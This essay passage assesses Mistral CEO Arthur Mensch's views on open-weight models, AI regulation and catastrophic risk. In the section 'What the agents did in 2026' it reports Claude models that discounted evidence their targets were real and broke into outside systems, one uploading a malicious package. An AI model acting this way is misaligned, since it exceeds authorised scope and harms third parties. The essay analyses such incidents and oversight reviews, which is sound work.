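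For the leverage argument to hold, Europe needs only an acceptable model, not the best one. The evidence that Mistral can provide one is mixed. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?*, published in 2026, described Mistral as clearly behind in the race for the best language models. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?*, on the French site Developpez, attributed the lost ground to a shortage of computing power and money. Yet customers kept buying, and TIME (2026) put Mistral's annualised revenue at $400 million in early 2026, about twenty times the figure a year before, with more than 100 major business clients.

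### Nobody can recall a published model

A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for abuse, block accounts and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this once people have downloaded a model's weights, and those people can also train the model further until it no longer refuses harmful requests.

"I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models," Mensch told TIME in 2024. "I only see benefits." He wanted European lawmakers to regulate how people used general-purpose models, not the models themselves. There was a reasonable case for this at the time. If criminals can learn little from a model that they couldn't find with a search engine, releasing it adds little danger and lets researchers and defenders use it too.

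The case for open models weakens as models become more capable. By 2026 Anthropic had Mythos, a model that, Nolan wrote, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities without human help. Mensch told the deputies that Mistral's models could find every vulnerability credited to Mythos. Even if that is true, it may not show that they are as good at hacking as Mythos, because a flaw is easier to find once it is known. If they are that good, publishing them would permanently give everyone the same ability. Otherwise, Mistral is a weaker substitute for Mythos than he implied.

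He had a strong point about defence, though. He said it was unthinkable for Mythos to scan the French army's code, since that would expose the code to a foreign supplier. The army needs a capable model on its own machines, but it doesn't need the rest of the world to have the same model. Mistral already installs software privately on customers' computers, and in January 2026 the armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement to run Mistral's models on national infrastructure, according to TIME. Private installation gives the customer most of the control that Mensch promised without the public release that worries his critics. But it means giving up the shared research and, with it, the freedom to switch hosts.

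### Two years to act, and a month until the cut-off

In the May 2026 hearing, Mensch said Europe had two years before it would be too late, because American companies could afford to take most of France's surplus electricity, about nine gigawatts on average, for data centres in that time. After that, he argued, Europeans who wanted to run AI would have to wait for new power stations. He warned that Europe would become a "vassal state" if it failed to act.

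The bottleneck is plausible, since power stations take years to build, but the two-year deadline seems too precise. Mistral itself aimed to reach one gigawatt only by 2029, after that deadline, and Mensch conceded that even this was not enough. He opposed using regulation as a defence against American companies, because they could afford more lawyers and lobbyists, and asked governments to direct public spending towards European AI instead. He had an interest in this remedy, since public bodies already provided about 20% of Mistral's software revenue.

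The following month, the US Commerce Department temporarily cut off foreign access to Mythos while European companies and governments were still trying to obtain it, Nolan reported. This was the best evidence for Mensch's warnings about access, and he called it "a validation of what we've been warning our customers about". The claim was fair, because he had told the deputies in May that the risk of a cut-off was not theoretical, and most buyers had probably not expected one so soon.

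The episode supports the case for open weights more than the case for Mistral. A downloaded model from any country, including the United States, would have kept running through the cut-off. European organisations that wanted Mythos for its hacking abilities could not have switched to Mistral if, as Nolan wrote, Mistral's models were not competitive with the leading American ones.

Mensch used the attention to renew his commitment to openness. On 17 June, *« On s'est retrouvés sous les projecteurs »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that he had promised a new open-weight model that summer, with early access in July. Mistral Large 4, which was out by 6 October, is probably that model, arriving a little late. It is unclear whether Mistral released its weights on open terms.

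### How many months behind?

At the end of September, Mensch told CNBC that Mistral's next model would narrow the gap with the Americans "very significantly" (Rakt, 2026, *Le grand coup de Mistral*). By 8 October, he was saying that Mistral was only a few months behind and would soon match OpenAI's results in mathematics (Rakt, 2026, *Adieu ChatGPT et Claude*). The next day, Journal du Net reported in the headline of *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) that he said Mistral would catch up within months.

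Being a few months behind does not mean being able to catch up in a few months. A company that stays four months behind will reach today's best level in four months, but its rivals will have moved on by then. To catch up, Mistral has to improve faster than they do.

The rankings show that Mistral has made progress, but not that it has caught up. Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, wrote on 6 October that Large 4 had made France third in the world for the power of its AI models. A ranking by country makes Mistral look stronger because it counts all the American companies as one competitor. In November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked individual models in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, and the top three came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

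A rank doesn't measure a lag in months, so Mensch's estimate could still be right. Mathematics will be a better test. On 6 October, two days before Rakt's article, OpenAI released its AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in computer science, as Scott Aaronson recounted in *The Mathocalypse*. If Mistral is only months behind, its models should be proving results of that difficulty by the spring of 2027.

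## What did he say about AI catastrophe, and does his argument hold?

No quotation from Mensch about existential risk, AGI or regulation has turned up in French coverage from February 2025. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. AFP's report on the TF1 interview, as Malay Mail carried it, deals only with the data centre, and so do his remarks to Le Parisien. The presenters at France Inter may well have asked him about the dangers on 10 February, since Radio France had billed the day as a debate on AI's promises and challenges, but no press account of his answers has turned up. He probably played down catastrophe that week, as he did in earlier and later interviews, but this is unconfirmed without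 a quotation.

The closest the coverage comes to Mensch's position on regulation is a report about one of his advisers, Cédric O. M.D. wrote on 7 February, citing the news site La Lettre, that O was using his influence to keep AI models unregulated.

Mensch's best-known remarks on the subject come from a New York Times interview that Fortune quoted in April 2024, well before the summit. "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," he said. "I'm a strong atheist. So I don't believe in AGI." Fortune ran the remarks again in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs' obsession with AI outsmarting humans* (Hogg, 2025), dated 4 February 2025, six days before the summit. According to an editor's note at the bottom, a version of the article first ran on 12 April 2024 (Hogg, 2024). Fortune updated some time references but still gave Mensch's age as 31 and described Elon Musk as speaking "earlier this week".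 Musk was predicting AI smarter than any single person by "the end of next year", which meant 2025, but anyone who trusts the new date will think he meant 2026.

### From "religious" to "negligence"

His later remarks are easier to date. Le Monde's English-language article *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence* reports what he told the newspaper and France Inter at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military code bases* covers what he said about cyberattacks in his parliamentary testimony. franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reports his attack on American competitors in June 2026. Constantin's *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026) recounts Mensch's September interview with CNBC, and Journal du Net covers his return to France Inter in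 October.

| Date | Where he spoke | On the warnings | Danger he accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | New York Times | A "very religious" fascination with AGI | Workers would have to retrain within about two years |
| February 2025 | French media | No remark found | No remark found |
| 20 February 2026 | Le Monde and France Inter | "mostly distraction tactics"; extreme risks "still science fiction" | Mass influence on opinion and votes |
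| 12 May 2026 | National Assembly inquiry | None in The Decoder's account | Models that can orchestrate cyberattacks |
| June 2026 | Reported by franceinfo on 10 June | "marketing de la peur" (marketing of fear), meant to "solidify monopolies" | None reported |
| 29 September 2026 | CNBC | "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" | AI agents that do unexpected things |
| 8 October 2026 | France Inter | Played down apocalyptic risks; no quotation | None reported |

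Mensch never took extinction seriously, and he always explained the warnings by the beliefs or motives of the people who gave them. In 2024 he described those people as believers carried away by a quasi-religious idea, but by 2026 he was describing them as strategists whose speeches were "very deliberately crafted" diversions. Someone who sincerely fears AGI isn't running a diversion, so the two explanations can't both be true of the same person, although the industry could include both types.

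Mensch also came to acknowledge more dangers, including those from agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser or a command line. He told CNBC that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", and that companies need systems to contain them. Safety researchers had been saying much the same for years. Mensch added that Mistral gives its business customers systems to monitor their agents.

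### The case against him in February 2025

Amodei made the opposing case most directly, in a statement on the summit that Anthropic published on 11 February 2025. He expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. He worried about people using AI to make biological and other weapons, and about powerful systems acting on their own in ways nobody intended. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans. He also wanted democracies to stay ahead in AI, which would benefit Anthropic as an American AI company.

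Bengio and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, were more cautious and harder to accuse of a commercial motive. Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian academic, and about 100 experts contributed. They found that experts broadly agreed that the AI of the time could not escape human control, but disagreed about the next several years. Some thought a loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to prepare for. Bengio and colleagues also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that wait for proof may act too late, while those that act early may impose rules that prove useless.

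A year later, Mensch called extreme risks "still science fiction." This roughly matched what these experts had agreed about existing systems, but it did not address the years ahead, about which the experts disagreed.

### Does it matter that AGI is vague?

AGI is a vague term. On 4 February 2025 the radio station France Culture released a discussion of whether general AI had any common definition, according to SCAI's *Professors interviewed in a France Culture podcast* (2025). Hogg describes AGI as AI that does tasks as well as people or better, while Musk's test was whether it is smarter than any one human. Mensch's complaint about forecasts of when AGI will arrive is fair, because a system could pass one test and fail the other, which makes the forecasts hard to score.

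But a model that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous whatever anyone calls it, and Mensch himself told the deputies that modern models could detect vulnerabilities, suggest exploits and orchestrate attacks. Bengio and colleagues mostly avoided the problem of definition by writing about "general-purpose AI" and discussing its abilities one at a time.

The line about atheism is funny, but it is a poor argument because machine intelligence, unlike divinity, can be tested. Anyone can check whether a machine proves theorems or writes working code, and the results have improved very quickly. Mensch's own descriptions of his work also make it harder for him to rule AGI out. He told students at his old engineering school in January 2026 that "our role is to transform megawatts into intelligence", according to École Polytechnique's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother*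 (2026). In October he told France Inter that Mistral had trained Large 4 with much more computing power, and that the model could therefore work for "hours and hours". If more megawatts keep producing more intelligence, he needs a reason to think the process will stop short of human ability, and he doesn't give one in these interviews.

### What the agents did in 2026

A scenario can be speculative, in the sense that there is little evidence for it, without being unlikely. There are no past cases of losing control of AI from which to calculate the odds, so the best available evidence is how existing systems behave when something goes wrong. There was far more of that evidence by late 2026 than at the time of the Paris summit.

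*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Constantin mentions the three that Anthropic had described in July. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models saw signs that their targets were real, but discounted those signs and carried on. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned, meaning that it went against the developer's intentions, but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

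Mensch's charge of negligence fits the configuration error well. If Anthropic had kept its tests offline, the break-ins would not have happened. But an open connection doesn't explain the more worrying part, which is that the models kept going after they had seen evidence that the systems were real. Negligence is also a strange argument for leaving companies alone, since governments usually send inspectors when an airline or a chemical plant is careless.

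In October 2026, METR, an American group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment carried a low risk of catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR said its best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

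Mensch was probably right that AI was not about to wipe anyone out in 2026. The agents in Anthropic's cases were recklessly pursuing tasks that people had set them. To take control from humanity, an AI would also have to act against people over a long period, avoid detection and resist attempts to shut it down, and these incidents don't show an AI doing that. But METR's main reason for reassurance weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral are all trying to build such models, and Mistral told CNBC that it had no plans to slow down.

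### Who gains from the rules?

Mensch's best argument is about regulation. Companies sometimes ask for rules that they can afford and their smaller rivals can't, which is a form of regulatory capture. In AI, a developer might have to test each model for dangerous abilities, document the results and pay outside auditors. Much of this work costs the same whether the company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If those fixed costs came to $10 million a year, they would be 2.5% of Mistral's annualised revenue in early 2026, which was about $400 million, and 0.025% for a rival with a hundred times the revenue.

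Mensch said that "regulation favours the big players", citing the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, according to the Luxembourg business magazine Paperjam. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and OpenAI and most of the American industry soon made similar calls, according to Baba Aissa's *« Dario a raison »* (2026). Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026) reported that three days after the essay, Mensch's company, Mistral, repeated his charge, accusing some companies of using the moment "to strengthen their market position". David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, also told tech companies to stop pretending that their motives for slowing down were purely altruistic.

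Mensch's rivals may well have mixed motives for warning about AI. But a company can profit from a true warning, as a lock-maker does when it warns of a real rise in burglaries. To show that AI isn't dangerous, Mensch would need evidence about AI rather than about his rivals' business plans.

Some of his rivals' behaviour is also hard to explain as marketing. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before his CNBC interview, saying the model did not meet its safety standards. A cancelled product brings in no money, though the decision could still have been meant as publicity. Earlier that month an Anthropic researcher had resigned and accused AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives".

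Many people who give such warnings have no AI company to protect. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI ever since. Ifri's *AI and Systemic Risks* announces a public dialogue between him and Mensch but doesn't record what either of them said. CeSIA, an independent think-tank in France, works on major AI risks. Its newsletter on the New Delhi summit, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, mocked a final declaration with seven "chakras" and, as the title puts it, zero constraints.

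Not all the sceptics are businessmen. Laurence Devillers, a professor at the Sorbonne, said much the same as Mensch in DirectIndustry's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025). The trade-union magazine NVO went further in *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (October 2026), writing that research had tirelessly refuted the idea of an AI that endangers humanity, and that tech giants used the idea to influence regulation. The point about influence is reasonable, and Ifri (2024) had already counted human extinction among the narratives that shape AI regulation. But NVO was wrong to say that research had refuted the idea, since Bengio and colleagues found experts divided.

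### Mistral's own lobbying

Mistral has as much interest in light rules as its rivals may have in heavy ones. TIME reported in 2024 that Mensch was vocal in the debates over the AI Act and wanted it to cover only the uses of general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy had proposed something similar in November 2023, with codes of conduct instead of binding rules for such models. Hogg reported Mensch's call for light regulation in Europe and suggested that it might explain some of Mensch's doubts about AI's dangers. If having a motive discredited Amodei's warnings, it would also discredit Mensch's reassurance.

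He only partly got his way. The Act does cover general-purpose models, but its heaviest duties apply mainly to those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it exempts smaller open models from some documentation requirements. This threshold weakens the capture argument, because it puts most of the burden on the largest developers. The threshold may not help Mistral for much longer, though, because the company's new data centres are meant for bigger training runs. In July 2025 Mensch was among the business leaders who asked the EU to delay parts of the Act by two years.

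The argument for regulating uses is decent, since the same model can summarise a CV or write a phishing email, and only the phishing email does harm. But a law that covered only customers' uses would have missed Anthropic's cases, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during the developer's own tests, before any customer misuse.

A slowdown could also help Mistral. The American lead would become permanent, as Mensch fears, if every company had to stop at its current level, but Mistral could catch up if only the most advanced developers had to stop. The effect depends on how governments write the rule, so Mensch would have a stronger case if he criticised particular proposals. In New Delhi, for instance, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Mensch could have asked who would run it and which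 companies it would inspect. According to Le Monde, he called Altman's and Amodei's warnings a distraction.

### The dangers he would rather discuss

In New Delhi, Mensch put the danger of "massive influence on how people think and how they vote" first. He had already described assistants such as ChatGPT and Grok as potential "thought control instruments" and warned of an "information oligopoly". In his speech at the summit, he also warned against concentrating AI power in a few corporations, according to Business Today's *AI Will Change How The Economy Is Run* (2026).

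The worry is reasonable. Every reader can see a newspaper's bias, but an assistant answers each person privately, and its owner can change how it talks about a candidate without telling anyone. If a slant in ChatGPT's answers had changed the minds of 1% of its weekly users in February 2025, it would have influenced four million people.

Still, this danger is partly speculative too. In Le Monde's account, Mensch gives no example of an assistant that has swung an election. He extrapolates from what the technology can do and who controls it, as do people who argue for the extreme risks he calls science fiction. His preferred answer, open models under local control, is close to what Mistral sells.

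Calling one danger a "distraction" implies that attention to it takes attention away from the other. That can happen, because ministers and journalists have limited time. But Bengio and colleagues covered the manipulation of public opinion and the concentration of the AI market in the same report as loss of control, and any distraction from safety at the Paris summit came from investment.

Mensch has also said that the greatest risk is people becoming complacent and lazy, according to an undated article in The Bridge Chronicle, an Indian news site (Chougule, *Mistral AI CEO cautions that the greatest risk of artificial intelligence*). He presents this as an alternative to fears of rogue machines, but complacency can also lead people to lose control of AI, even if no machine rebels. An accountant who has let software do the books for ten years may no longer notice its mistakes. Bengio and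 colleagues called the large-scale version "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions and stop checking them because they trust the system too much or can no longer follow what it does.
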